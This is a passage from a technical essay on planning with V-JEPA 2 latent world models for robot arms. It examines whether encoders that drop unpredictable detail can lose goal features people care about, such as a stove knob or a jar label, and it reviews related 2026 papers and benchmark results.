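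In the second laboratory, the team also compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Cosmos, a video-generation model that predicts the result of each candidate action in its own latent space. Cosmos had learned from 20 million hours of video, and the team trained it further on Droid. Both models planned with the cross-entropy method on the same kind of graphics card.

| | V-JEPA 2-AC | Cosmos |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates per round | 800 | 80 |
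| Time per action | 16 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Reach | 100 | 80 |
| Grasp a cup / a box | 60 / 20 | 0 / 20 |
| Pick and place a cup / a box | 80 / 50 | 0 / 0 |

V-JEPA 2-AC evaluated ten times as many candidates as Cosmos in a fifteenth of the time, making it about 150 times faster per candidate. A full pick-and-place attempt takes 18 actions, so planning takes about 5 minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC and 72 minutes with Cosmos.

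This is good evidence that planning with JEPA latents is practical on a real robot. It is weaker evidence that the latents themselves are better for planning, because the planner considered a tenth as many candidates with Cosmos, and the two models differ in size, architecture and training data.

### Three photographs for one cup

The pick-and-place results depended on help from the experimenters. A planner that looks one action ahead can fail when its only goal is a photograph of the cup in its final place. To fetch the cup, the arm first has to move away from its position in the photograph, which can raise the energy. Moving the empty gripper straight to that position lowers the energy immediately but leaves the cup behind.

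Assran and colleagues therefore gave the planner two sub-goal photographs before the final one. It worked toward a photograph of the cup in the gripper for 4 steps, then one of the cup near its destination for 10, then one of the cup in its final place for 4. By choosing this order, the experimenters had already decided that the robot should grasp the cup before carrying it, which solved part of the planning problem in advance. Because the planner switched photographs at fixed times, it would move on to the second one even if the grasp had failed.

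The goal photographs also showed the robot. For a reaching task, the photograph has to show the arm at its destination, because the arm's position is the entire goal. If someone photographed a tidy kitchen counter without the robot in the picture, every patch covered by the arm would add to the energy until the arm left the frame. The energy also compares patches at the same place in the grid, so a phone picture taken from another angle would probably differ from the robot's view in almost every patch. In practice, the photograph would have to come from the robot's own camera.

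### Where the energy is lowest

Assran and colleagues also checked whether the energy was lowest at the correct action. For one reaching task, they calculated the energy for many horizontal movements and compared the lowest-energy movement with the one that would have reached the goal. The correct movement was −0.1 along one axis, or 10 centimetres, and the energy was lowest near −0.05, which is in the right direction but only about half the distance.

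Replanning makes this less serious. If every movement covered half the remaining distance, 10 centimetres would shrink to 5 after one step and 2.5 after two. This fits the team's results on the robot, where the gripper moved closer to the goal at every step in three reaching tasks and ended up within 4 centimetres. The energy also changed smoothly around its minimum, at least in the region they plotted, with no separate dips where a search could get stuck.

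Part of the error came from the camera's position. The predictor receives movements in the robot's coordinates but has to infer from the picture which way those coordinates point, even though the robot's base is often out of view. The team tried several camera positions by hand, picked one that worked well, and kept it for every trial.

The team later measured how much the camera's position matters. With the camera at various angles around the table, the arm made 200 random movements of about 5 centimetres each, and the planner had to infer each movement from the frames before and after it. The inferred movements were off by about 1.6 centimetres on average. Most of the error was a rotation that grew almost in proportion to the camera angle. A robot could in principle correct for this by making some random movements first and measuring the rotation, but the team didn't do this in its trials.

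Besides the camera and the reliance on images as goals, the V-JEPA 2 paper lists the difficulty of planning far ahead. Errors build up when the predictor works from its own predictions for many steps, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length.

### What the trials left out

A trial counted as a success if the robot did the named task, such as placing the cup. For reaching, the team also measured the distance between the gripper and its target. None of these results shows whether the rest of the final scene matched the photograph.

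This was reasonable for the trials, which tested whether the arm could handle objects in unfamiliar rooms. But the trials don't show whether the robot's encoding of a goal photograph includes everything the person cares about in it. If the encoder didn't represent stove knobs at all, every success rate could have been the same. Testing for the knob would require a goal photograph with the knob off, a starting scene with it on, and a count of how often the robot turned it off.

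The encoder also could not adapt to such a goal, because it learned its invariances from over a million hours of internet video without any record of actions, and its training ended before any robot data was used. Levy and colleagues suggest that actions help an encoder keep information about the things a robot can affect. If so, V-JEPA 2's encoder was trained without that benefit.

The human choices that shaped the encoder were about recognition. Assran and colleagues filtered their largest source of video for scenes resembling four existing datasets. Three were collections of labelled actions, which made up 95 percent of the weighting, and the fourth was a collection of cooking videos, which made up 5 percent. The team also used scores on recognising objects and actions to decide when to end the main phase of training. Like the probes, these scores would not reveal the loss of a detail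 that no label depends on.

The V-JEPA 2 paper notes that a model that predicts latents is limited by the information in those latents, and gives this as the reason for testing the encoder on classification.

Freezing the encoder also let the team train with little robot video, because the predictor could build on an encoder that already represented objects and their positions. Training the encoder on the robot data as well might have taught it to represent what the arm does, but it might also have lost some of what it had learned from the much more varied internet video.

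### Later systems

Several systems published in 2026 use the same latents or their successors. Some keep the photograph as the goal, and others replace it.

In *V-JEPA 2.1*, Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) changed the encoder and kept the rest of the robot procedure almost the same. They found that local information about a scene was hard to extract from V-JEPA 2's latents. They attribute this to its training loss, which covers only the hidden patches, so the latents of visible patches can hold information about the whole scene at the expense of local detail. They added a loss on the visible patches and trained several layers of the encoder, not just the last, to make predictions. This matters especially for goal photographs, because all their patches are visible.

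In robot trials with a cup, Mur-Labadia and colleagues found that grasping succeeded 70 percent of the time with the new encoder and 60 percent with the old one. Planning eight actions ahead raised the grasping success rate to 80 percent, while the success rate for placing the cup stayed at 80 percent. Each figure is based on ten tasks, so a 10-point gain is one more success, and the robot results are only weak evidence of an improvement. Most of the remaining failures happened because the gripper closed too early or opened slightly on the way. Mur-Labadia and colleagues also report that V-JEPA 2 did worse when it planned further ahead, whereas Assran and colleagues had found that longer plans worked reasonably well but took more time.

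*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) removes the need for hand-made sub-goal photographs by planning with V-JEPA 2's latents at two levels. The higher level searches for a rough route to the final photograph, using a second predictor that learns to make larger jumps within stretches of up to four seconds. The first predicted latent on this route becomes the goal for the ordinary planner, which searches for the individual movements to reach it. Both levels replan as new pictures arrive. Along with the photograph, the system receives the arm's position at the goal.

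With a single goal photograph, the original one-level planner never succeeded at picking up and placing a cup or a box. The two-level planner succeeded in 70 percent of 50 trials with the cup and 60 percent of 50 with the box. In tasks that involved opening or closing a drawer, the success rate rose from 30 percent with the one-level planner to 70 percent with the two-level planner. The drawer tasks are the closest these experiments come to the stove knob, because the photograph differs from the present scene in the position of a fixture. But a drawer takes up much more of the picture than a knob.

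V-JEPA 2-AC encodes its goal from a real photograph, so the goal latent contains everything the encoder registers. The two-level method's intermediate goals are predictions, and the predictor may have averaged out some of those details. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* suggests that rough intermediate goals can lose details the lower level needs for precise movements, and reports that most failures were near misses or errors in judging things like depth.

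*H-JEPA* (2026) goes further and trains a separate latent for each level, without V-JEPA's encoder. The higher levels drop fast features that are unpredictable over their longer time spans and keep the slow ones. Scoring goals in these coarser latents gave better plans than planning at a single level and took less computation. The method improved planning on recorded robot videos, but nobody had yet tried it on a physical robot. The results support the idea that dropping detail can make planning easier, but they don't show whether the dropped details include something the person wanted.

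*V-JEPA Policy* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the photograph with an instruction in words. The system predicts future latents of the frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder and passes information from this prediction to a second network that generates the movements. It learns from demonstrations and doesn't search for actions that minimise a distance. On two real tasks with a two-armed robot, clearing a table and racking saucers, it succeeded in 18 of 40 trials. When the team first trained the predictor on Droid videos with written instructions but no actions, it succeeded in 32. The best comparison system succeeded in 39.

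Zhang and colleagues also swapped the encoder, leaving the rest of the system unchanged, and tested each version on simulated tasks with changes in lighting, textures, camera angles and other conditions. The version with V-JEPA 2.1 succeeded in 79 percent of tests, compared with 67 percent for DINOv2 and 46 percent for a network trained to compress and rebuild video. Under changed lighting, V-JEPA 2.1 succeeded in 97 percent of tests and the rebuilding network in 32 percent. The researchers suggest that the rebuilding network may use too much of its latent for details of appearance.

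This result fits the designers' argument that a robot is better off without much of the detail in a picture, but it doesn't show that V-JEPA 2.1 fails to encode the lighting. The network that generates the movements learned from demonstrations which parts of the latent to use, so it could ignore a change in the light that the encoder encodes. V-JEPA 2-AC's planner has no demonstrations from which to learn which parts to use.

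## When the unpredictable detail is what the person wanted

Good results under changed lighting count in an encoder's favour only because the lighting was irrelevant to the tasks. When someone uses a photograph of a kitchen as a goal, the lighting or any other detail might be part of what they want. The details fall into four groups, depending on whether a model can learn to predict them and whether the person intended them as part of the goal.

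| | The person meant it | The person did not mean it |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Place of the mug | Shadow on the worktop |
| Unpredictable | Stove knob, wording of the label | Leaves outside the window |

The shadow, the knob and the label show that an unpredictable detail can be relevant and a predictable one irrelevant. The designers take their examples from the other cases: the path of a moving object, which is predictable and relevant, and the position of each leaf, which is neither.

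Omitting the leaves from the representation does no harm. They will have moved by the time the robot starts work, and the arm could not put them back, so encoding them would only add a mismatch to the energy.

The mug should be the safest case, but training can lose part of it too. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) compares three safeguards against collapse: a target encoder, VICReg and SIGReg. In a task with cups, all three produced latents that mixed tipped cups with upright ones. When the goal was forty steps away, planning failed in 38 to 52 percent of trials. Whether a cup tips presumably depends on the robot's own movements, so unpredictability is an unlikely cause. The paper's explanation is that preventing collapse does not make distances between latents meaningful.

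With the shadow, the encoder may make the opposite error and keep a feature nobody wanted, as the small models did with fixed background noise. But V-JEPA 2 may be less prone to this error. In *JEPA-VLA*, Miao, Feng and colleagues (2026) froze V-JEPA 2, DINOv2 and SigLIP and trained a small network on the latents of each. V-JEPA 2's latents gave the best estimates of where the robot arm and the relevant objects were, but the worst estimates of lighting and background, which the benchmark varied without changing the actions the robot needed.

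Miao and colleagues describe V-JEPA 2 as good at discarding unpredictable factors. But the lighting stayed constant throughout each recording, so it was about as predictable as anything in the video, and something other than unpredictability must have contributed to V-JEPA 2 capturing less of it than DINOv2. One possible reason is that the network received two frames when it estimated positions but only one when it estimated lighting, and a video encoder may work poorly on a single frame. V-JEPA 2 may still capture some lighting, so a shadow that has moved since the morning could add to the energy.

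The designers' account would do damage in the cases of the knob and the label, because people do care about such details. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) gives the example of a robot making coffee for someone who cares about the brand and flavour as well as which way up the cup is. The brand usually appears only as a few words on the packet.

### Predictable from what?

Whether a detail is predictable depends on what the prediction starts from. A model that predicts the next frame can copy a knob's position from the present one, while V-JEPA has to predict it from the rest of the room. The person's photograph adds a third case, because hours may pass before the robot compares it with the kitchen. The entries below are reasoned guesses.

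| Detail | From the previous frame | From the rest of the room, with the detail hidden | From a photograph taken that morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of the mug | Yes | Largely, if part of it shows | Poorly |
| Stove knob | Yes | Weakly | Poorly |
| Wording of the label | Yes | Hardly | Yes, if it is the same jar |
| Shadow | Yes | Largely | Only with the time and the weather |
| Leaves | Roughly | No | No |

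Only the leaves are hard to predict in every column. The label is hard to predict only when V-JEPA's mask hides it, and the mug and the knob become hard to predict over a day when people use the kitchen.

Whether a model can predict a change also depends on whether it is given the action that caused it. *H-JEPA* includes a theorem about models that predict the next latent from the present latent and an action. The smallest squared error such a model can reach is at least the variance in the next latent that would remain if the whole present state and the action were known. The error can be zero only if the present latent and the action together determine the next latent. When a robot turns a knob, its recorded action accounts for the change, but an internet video of a cook turning one doesn't show the cook's decision, so the change adds to the error of any encoder that represents the knob.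 V-JEPA 2's encoder learned by filling in hidden regions, so the theorem does not apply directly, but it also learned without actions and so lacked the same information.

*H-JEPA* shows that a background can fill the latent only if it differs between recordings, because a regulariser prevents a constant latent. The fixed-camera simulations therefore needed no extra safeguard, but Droid did, because its scene changes with every recording.

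Rare settings create a different problem. In the earlier example, where the knob was on in 30 of 100 clips, always answering "off" gave an average absolute error of 0.6. If the knob is on in only one clip, the error falls to 0.02, so by this measure the knob is highly predictable. But that one clip shows the situation in which someone would want a robot to turn the stove off.

### Goals that depart from the default

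People rarely ask a robot for something that would happen anyway, so a goal photograph often shows a state the room would not reach by itself. A mug left by the sofa, for example, stays there until someone moves it. A model trained to forecast ordinary video learns how things usually go, which is a poor guide to the details someone had a reason to ask for. Those details also tend to depend on people's choices, which are hard to predict. Goal photographs are therefore likely to contain a larger share of hard-to-predict details than scenes in general.

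The mug example shows that this argument is too broad. A forecast would wrongly leave the mug by the sofa, but the latent can still represent where the mug is, which is all the planner needs. An unusual goal position is therefore not a problem if the encoder represents positions. The argument still applies to features that depend on a choice and affect little else in the video, such as which of two similar jars is on the counter. It also applies when the goal is a prediction instead of a photograph, as with the intermediate goals of the two-level planner.

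Another objection is that internet video is full of people acting on purpose. Cooks turn off the stove when they finish and put lids back on jars, so a forecast learned from such videos already includes much of what people want. The nearest experimental evidence comes from Miao and colleagues, who trained a small network to predict how the positions of the arm and the relevant objects would change over the next ten steps of a successful demonstration. The network made smaller errors with V-JEPA 2's latents than with those of DINOv2 or SigLIP.

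Miao and colleagues take this to mean that V-JEPA 2 has learned how scenes evolve when a task goes well. But the small network learned from demonstrations of the tasks, so some of its knowledge of success must have come from them. V-JEPA 2 may have mainly contributed an accurate representation of how arms and objects move.

Even a perfect forecast of purposeful behaviour would describe only what people usually do. In *What Matters to You?*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023) imagine a robot cleaning a kitchen counter for someone who wants plates stacked by colour and the robot kept away from an expensive espresso machine. Such wishes vary between households. An encoder that favours typical features may leave out the whole goal of someone who wants one particular jar, though it loses little for someone with typical wishes.

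### An unpredictable cue that decides the reward

Pendharkar built the disputed case in images small enough to control completely. Each image in the main environment is a grey square of 12 by 12 pixels. A 3-by-3-pixel patch in one corner is in one of two states, and the background is a pattern of waves that moves in a fixed, predictable way.

The design varies two properties of the patch independently. The patch is *controllable* if the agent's action changes it, and *relevant* if the agent earns a reward by choosing the action that matches the patch's current state. An *exogenous* patch, which the agent cannot change, keeps its state from one step to the next with a probability that Pendharkar can set anywhere from 0.5 to 1. At 1 the patch never changes, and at 0.5 each new state is a coin flip. This probability does not affect relevance, so Pendharkar can vary how predictable a feature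 is without changing how important it is.

Pendharkar trained the same encoder with six objectives and tested each latent with a linear probe while the patch was in full view. The table gives the probe's accuracy for an exogenous, relevant patch that changes by coin flip, so guessing scores 0.50. The second environment is a grid world with a marker for the agent and a drifting texture.

| Training objective | Extra signal | Main environment | Grid world |
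|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding pixels | None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| JEPA | None | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| JEPA, action-conditioned | Actions | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| JEPA, controllability-based | Actions | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| JEPA, inverse dynamics | Random actions | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| JEPA, reward-grounded | Reward labels | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An *inverse-dynamics* objective trains the network to predict which action the agent took between two frames. The higher scores in the grid world, 0.60 and 0.61, varied widely between the three runs. Pendharkar suspects that the random actions sometimes carried a little information about the patch by chance.

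The latents had not collapsed, since in the main environment they varied along roughly 40 directions even when they omitted the patch. As the latent grew from 16 to 1,024 numbers, the probe's accuracy for plain JEPA rose only from 0.51 to 0.56, while the reward-grounded version scored 1.00 up to 512 numbers and 0.91 at 1,024. In a third environment, JEPA kept the patch perfectly when it never changed but scored 0.61 when it changed by coin flip. Pixel reconstruction scored 1.00 in both cases.

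Pendharkar also measured how far apart the two states are in latent space, and compared this with their distance under *bisimulation*, a theory that defines the distance between two states by the rewards they lead to. The bisimulation distance is 1, because the same action earns a reward in one state and nothing in the other. The latent distances use a different unit, which adjusts for the spread of the latents. They were 0.105 for JEPA and about 2 for pixel reconstruction, in a single run.

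In this setting, a reward signal fixes the problem. A reward-grounded JEPA kept the patch in both cases where it was relevant and dropped it in the two where it was not, whereas pixel reconstruction kept it every time. The reward signal can be sparse. With labels on 400 of the 20,000 training steps (2 percent), the probe's accuracy was 0.77, just above the 0.75 that Pendharkar counts as keeping the feature, though the probe was still wrong almost a quarter of the time. With labels on 5 percent of steps, its accuracy was 1.00.

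Pendharkar writes that every objective keeps a feature that is both controllable and relevant, but in his full results plain and action-conditioned JEPA score 0.51 on it, no better than on the exogenous patch. This is odd for the action-conditioned version, because the controllable patch's present state and the action together determine its next state. Unpredictability therefore can't be the whole explanation. The moving dot in the earlier experiments was also lost, although its path followed from known actions. A model may drop a small feature in favor of a rich, regular background even when the predictor has enough information to predict that feature.

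The robot in the kitchen can turn the knob, so the knob is controllable and relevant. It can't rewrite the label, so the label is exogenous, but it is still relevant because it determines which jar to pick up. In Pendharkar's environments, JEPA lost the counterparts of both the knob and the label.

The study has a single author and uses tiny synthetic images. Pendharkar says that it does not show V-JEPA, or any other pretrained model, failing at a real task, and that it does not estimate how often the problem occurs in natural video. A coin flip is also an extreme case, since real knobs and labels stay put from frame to frame. For a model that predicts the next frame, they resemble the unchanging patch, which JEPA kept. Under V-JEPA's mask they are closer to the coin flip, although the surroundings may offer some clues. The experiment shows that a JEPA can leave out a visible feature that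 determines the right action, but not where large models fall between the two extremes.

### Why the designers may be right about most video

Almost all the unpredictable detail in a natural scene is clutter. Suppose a scene has 1,000 unpredictable details and people care about five of them. An encoder that drops all 1,000 is right about 995, which works very well for recognising actions. But if a goal photograph were taken to show one of the five, the robot would fail every time, because the encoder would have dropped the detail that mattered.

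Robot experiments support the first half of this. Miao and colleagues added V-JEPA 2's latents to a system that turns images and instructions into movements, and tested it on simulated tasks with altered conditions. Success rose from 18.9 to 25.6 percent overall, from 26.3 to 38.0 percent with altered lighting, and from 10.1 to 23.9 percent with altered backgrounds. *La-JEPA* (2026) replaced V-JEPA 2.1's latents with those of a network trained to compress and rebuild video. With several extra robustness measures, the replacement reached 68.9 percent on the same benchmark, matching what the V-JEPA version reached without them.

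Such tests alter only irrelevant details, so their scores don't measure whether a model has lost a relevant one. Other experiments have the same gap. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) hides two meaningful numbers, which change only through known actions, among 100 numbers of pure noise. *CF-JEPA* (2026), which separates what the robot can control from what it cannot, also uses distractors that are irrelevant to the task. It assumes that the uncontrollable part of a scene never affects the controllable part, and notes that a person working next to the robot would break this assumption. These designs cover the cells of the mug and the leaves, where the person wants the predictable details and not the unpredictable ones.

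*VJEPA* (2026), which stands for variational JEPA and is not Meta's model, describes highly random features as nuisances to filter out while keeping what the model needs to predict the scene. But it adds a separate component for constraints such as goals, to bridge the gap between "what is physically possible" and "what is task-relevant". This implies that prediction alone does not identify what is task-relevant.

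The work on predictive closure supports the designers, since it found that an unpredictable feature can survive if it helps to predict others. A stove knob might do so, because it affects the flame, the steam and what the cook does next. Pendharkar's results with an inverse-dynamics objective also support them. When the agent chose the right action most of the time, its actions revealed the state of the patch, and the probe's accuracy rose from 0.52 to 1.00. But that network received the actions as training signals, while one trained on ordinary video would have to infer a cook's reactions from the pictures, which is weaker evidence.

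The encoder also receives the whole goal photograph, with nothing masked, so it may still encode a detail that was unpredictable behind the mask, as partly happened with the lesions in the CT scans. But Pendharkar's encoders also received the complete image, and the probe still could not find the patch. Only a test on a particular detail can establish whether the encoder represents it.

### Measuring what people consider relevant

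If predictability doesn't settle relevance, researchers need some way to find out what people care about and compare it with an encoder's latent. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, reviewed over 100 papers on robot learning and concluded that it is unreasonable to expect robot and human representations to match without deliberate effort. They propose this measure of the match:

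$$\psi(\phi_R,\phi_H)=-\min_F\sum_{s}\big\|F^{\top}\phi_R(o_R)-\phi_H(o_H)\big\|_2^2-\lambda\,\dim(\Phi_R)$$

- $\phi_R(o_R)$ is the robot's latent for its view of a situation $s$, and $\phi_H(o_H)$ is the person's mental representation of the same situation.
- $F$ is the linear map that best recovers the person's representation from the robot's.
- $\dim(\Phi_R)$ is the number of values in the robot's latent, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily size counts.

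The first term falls if the latent leaves out something the person cares about, such as the label. The second penalises a large latent, on the reasoning that it has more room for irrelevant features such as the shadow. V-JEPA 2-AC's latent has about 360,000 numbers per frame, so it would score badly on the second term.

The map $F$ works like a linear probe, because it can extract the knob from the latent and discard the rest. V-JEPA 2-AC's energy has no such map. Tian, Xu and colleagues use a different criterion that suits a planner relying on distances. They take three videos and check which of two is more similar to the third, once according to the person and once by distance in the latent. The two representations agree if the answers match.

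The same test works with photographs of the kitchen. Photo A shows the knob off and the shadow on the left. Photo B shows the knob off and the shadow on the right. Photo C shows the knob on and the shadow on the left. The person who wants the stove off says that A is more like B than C. Suppose that moving the shadow changes the latent by 40 units and turning the knob changes it by 5. Then the encoder wrongly places A closer to C, although a probe could recover the knob's position perfectly from the latent.

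Tian, Xu and colleagues tested this in simulations in which a robot arm pushes objects to a target area. A simulated person preferred that the arm push the objects together, not one at a time. For each encoder, they scored videos by how closely their latents matched those of a preferred demonstration, then correlated the scores with the simulated person's reward. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean none.

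| Encoder | Franka arm | Franka arm, distracting objects | Kuka arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned on 150 of the person's rankings | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| MVP, tuned on images of the task | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| MVP | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Trained on ImageNet | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| R3M | 0.03 | −0.17 | −0.14 |

MVP learned from partly masked images, and R3M from first-person video. Without information about the person's preferences, these encoders produced latents whose distances were almost unrelated to what the person wanted. Extra training on pictures of the task helped only slightly, which suggests that the encoders lacked the person's judgement rather than familiarity with the scene. None of these encoders was a JEPA, so V-JEPA's latents might do better or worse.

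Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, ran experiments with a real robot and a real user's preferences. In three tasks, the user wanted the gripper to lift a cup by its handle so that nothing touched the water inside, to hold a bag of chips by the edge without crushing the contents, and to hold a fork by the handle and place it gently in a bowl. The user ranked 20 sets of videos per task. Each method then ranked many more videos automatically, and the team retrained the robot on those rankings. The user judged the robot's behaviour in 15 arrangements of each task.

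| Source of the rankings | Cup | Fork | Bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (robot before retraining) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Encoder tuned on the user's 20 rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| MVP | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| R3M | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The scores are the share of arrangements in which the robot did what the user preferred. Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 amount to two or three arrangements and could be due to chance, but the tuned encoder scored highest of the three in every task. V-JEPA 2-AC usually grasped its cup with one finger inside. A photograph of the cup in its final place looks the same whichever way the robot grasped it, so no encoder could recover a preference about the grasp from it.

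Both studies begin with preferences for one task. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to find the features that matter to people across tasks. Ten participants each answered 100 questions about which two of three robot motions were most alike. The team used the answers to train a network whose features predicted the true ones, height above the table and distance from a laptop, about twice as well as those of an untrained network. A version trained on nine participants' answers worked about as well for the tenth. However, the team had described both features to the participants beforehand, and the network received the positions of the robot and the objects, not images. The study shows that similarity judgements can convey known features, but gives weaker evidence that they can reveal features nobody has named.

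With eye tracking, nobody has to describe the important features in advance. In *GazeAct*, Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026) recorded where 20 people looked while operating a robot through its cameras, in 12,000 demonstrations of 40 tasks. They trained a robot system to attend to the same parts of the image, and its average success on 18 real tasks rose from 48.1 to 58.6 percent. They say that many failures come from missing small regions such as handles and buttons, which are much like a stove knob. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) likewise found that a system trained without gaze data often spread its attention over irrelevant background.

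Gaze shows what an operator needs to see to act, which is only part of what a person wants from the result. For example, someone who has already checked a jar's label may not look at it again while moving the jar to the counter.

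## How a lost detail changes the plan

The planner compares end states only by their energy, regardless of what the person wanted from the photograph. Losing a detail therefore changes the plan only by changing the energy, and the effect depends on whether the detail is not encoded, averaged out or outweighed.

### Equal energies

If the encoder does not register the knob, end states that differ only in the knob's position have equal energy, and what happens to the knob depends on the path the arm takes. If the stove was on when the robot started, it will probably stay on, because reaching for the knob takes the arm away from its place in the photograph, which raises the energy for several steps without lowering it at the end. If the stove was off and the gripper turns it on by brushing the knob while moving the mug, the energy doesn't change, so no later plan corrects the mistake.

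If two jars differed only in a label the encoder left out, the planner would pick whichever jar lowered the energy sooner, probably the nearer one. If experimenters placed the jars at random, the robot would fetch the right one about half the time, which could look like a partly learned skill. With only one jar on the shelf, the problem wouldn't show.

In the extreme case, the encoder drops nearly everything. An, Wu and colleagues (2026) produced this case in *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* by training LeWorldModel without its regulariser on a simulated task of moving between two rooms. The encoder collapsed, and the typical distance between two latents fell from about 18 to 0.006. Success fell from 96–99 percent to 33 percent. All plans had almost the same energy, yet a third of attempts still reached the goal, perhaps because some goals were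 close to the start. A moderate success rate is therefore weak evidence that the energy guided the robot.

### Averages over what might happen

V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor can copy the setting of a visible knob, so it only has to average over the possibilities when something hides the knob or when an action has an uncertain result.

If a pan hides the knob, the predictor fills in the typical setting for every plan that leaves the pan in place. The mismatch at the knob then adds the same amount to the energy of all these plans, so it doesn't affect how they rank. The robot could learn the real setting by moving the pan, but learning it doesn't lower a plan's energy.

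The amounts are exactly equal only if the numbers that encode the knob's state encode nothing else that the plan affects. Suppose one number in the latent rises both when the knob is on and when the mug is further left. A wrong guess about the knob could then lead the planner to place the mug slightly off target. Other numbers that depend only on the mug would counteract this, so the effect is probably small.

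Averaging does affect which plan is chosen when it differs between plans. In the earlier example, one number was +1 when the knob was off and −1 when it was on. Suppose the knob is on, the goal photograph shows it off, and the gripper sometimes slips when turning it. The table gives the difference between the predicted number and the goal's +1.

| Action | Chance that the knob ends up off | Difference if the predictor returns the median | Difference if it returns the mean |
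|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the knob alone | 0% | 2 | 2 |
| Turn it with a poor grip | 40% | 2 | 1.2 |
| Turn it with a better grip | 60% | 0 | 0.8 |

V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor was trained on absolute errors, so its ideal prediction is the median. With that prediction, the poor grip is scored as if it were certain to fail and the better grip as if it were certain to work. A predictor trained on squared errors returns the mean, and the differences in the last column equal the average difference the robot would end up with. This is no longer true if the energy also squares the differences. For the poor grip, the squared difference based on the prediction is 1.44, but the average squared difference after the attempt is 2.4, so uncertain actions look better than they are.

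In *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained their predictors on squared errors and got their best results overall with a squared energy. They list the resulting averaging over possible outcomes as a limitation, but argue that it did little harm in their tests because the outcomes of actions were nearly certain and the robot could replan. In less predictable settings, they expect the predictor to need either an extra input for what the context doesn't determine, as LeCun proposed, or a diffusion model.

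### A label, an arm and a shadow

When the encoder registers a detail, the effect on the plan depends on the detail's size. For illustration, suppose there are 256 patches. The energy is the difference between the predicted latent and the goal latent, averaged over those patches. Averaging instead of summing divides every energy by the same number, so it doesn't change the ranking of plans.

| Mismatch with the photograph | Patches affected | Difference in each patch | Added to the energy | Added if differences are squared |
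|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jar with the wrong label | 1 | 0.8 | 0.003 | 0.0025 |
| Arm out of place | 20 | 0.3 | 0.023 | 0.0070 |
| Shadow has moved | 60 | 0.1 | 0.023 | 0.0023 |

The label causes the largest change in any single patch, but it adds only about an eighth as much to the energy as the arm or the shadow does. Suppose one plan ends with the right jar on the counter but the arm out of place, and has an energy of 0.023. Another ends with the wrong jar but the arm in place, and has an energy of 0.003. The planner picks the second plan because its energy is lower. It would pick the right jar only if the arm's mismatch were below 0.04 per patch.

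The shadow is less harmful than its size suggests. If no plan can move it back, it adds the same 0.023 to every plan and does not change their ranking. It would matter if a plan could change it, for instance by holding the arm where it casts a similar shadow.

A planner that looked far enough ahead could also return the arm to its place after fetching either jar. The arm would then match the goal image, and the label would determine which plan had the lower energy, if the predictions were accurate enough. If prediction errors shifted each plan's energy at random, with a standard deviation of 0.01, the plan with the right jar would have the lower energy only 59 percent of the time. A planner that looks one action ahead, as V-JEPA 2-AC did in its trials, would not get as far as comparing the jars, because swapping them starts with moving the arm away.

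Squaring the differences gives more weight to a large mismatch in a few patches. In the last column, the label adds more to the energy than the shadow does, and about a third as much as the arm. Terver and colleagues found that the squared distance gave better planning than the absolute distance in most cases. For example, V-JEPA 2-AC placed an object successfully in 33.1 percent of simulated attempts with the squared distance and 30.9 percent with the absolute. Their tasks didn't depend on small details, so the comparison doesn't show whether a squared energy would make the planner take the label into account.

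### Encoders and planners compared by success

Terver and colleagues kept the encoders frozen, trained new predictors on top of them, and varied one part of the system at a time. Their tasks included moving a point through a maze, passing through a door in a wall, pushing a T-shaped block (Push-T) and reaching with a simulated arm (Metaworld). They also trained on the Droid recordings and tested in Robocasa, a simulated kitchen, and on 16 videos of a real Franka arm. For the videos, they scored how closely the planned movement matched the recorded one, without running the plan on a robot.

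The encoder comparison covered DINOv2, DINOv3, V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2, all about the same size and producing 256 patches per frame. Planning worked clearly better with the DINO encoders. DINOv3 clearly beat DINOv2 only in Robocasa and on the real videos, which look more like the photographs DINOv3 was trained on. V-JEPA 2 is much better than DINOv2 at recognising motion, but that advantage did not carry over to planning, where the encoder processes each frame separately.

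Terver and colleagues suggest that DINO separates objects more sharply than V-JEPA, so that moving an object changes only a few patches. V-JEPA would spread each object over overlapping sets of patches, which makes the object's movement harder for the predictor to learn. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, the failures don't come from missing information, because V-JEPA's latents still contain the objects in a form that is harder to predict.

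Comparisons of complete systems gave more mixed results. DINO-WM, an earlier system, predicts DINOv2's latents. The first two columns are success rates in percent, and the last is the score on the real videos.

| System | Robocasa, reach | Robocasa, place | Real videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 19.1 | 21.7 | 39.4 |
| V-JEPA 2-AC, retrained | 16.2 | 33.1 | 42.9 |
| Terver and colleagues' best system, with DINOv3 | 25.4 | 30.7 | 48.2 |

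V-JEPA 2-AC placed objects more often than either system built on DINO. But success rates in Robocasa had standard deviations between 7 and 17 points, so only the larger gaps are meaningful. The systems also differ in their predictors and training.

Terver and colleagues retrained V-JEPA 2-AC because they found an error in its published code. In the two-step part of the training, the code taught the predictor to repeat its own first prediction instead of predicting the next frame. The published model scored much lower on the real videos than the retrained one, although pictures generated from the two models' predictions looked very similar. Predictions that look convincing as pictures therefore don't guarantee good plans.

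The search method can also cause failures. The next table shows DINO-WM's success rates with the same encoder and training but different planners. Gradient descent adjusts a single plan step by step in the direction that lowers its energy.

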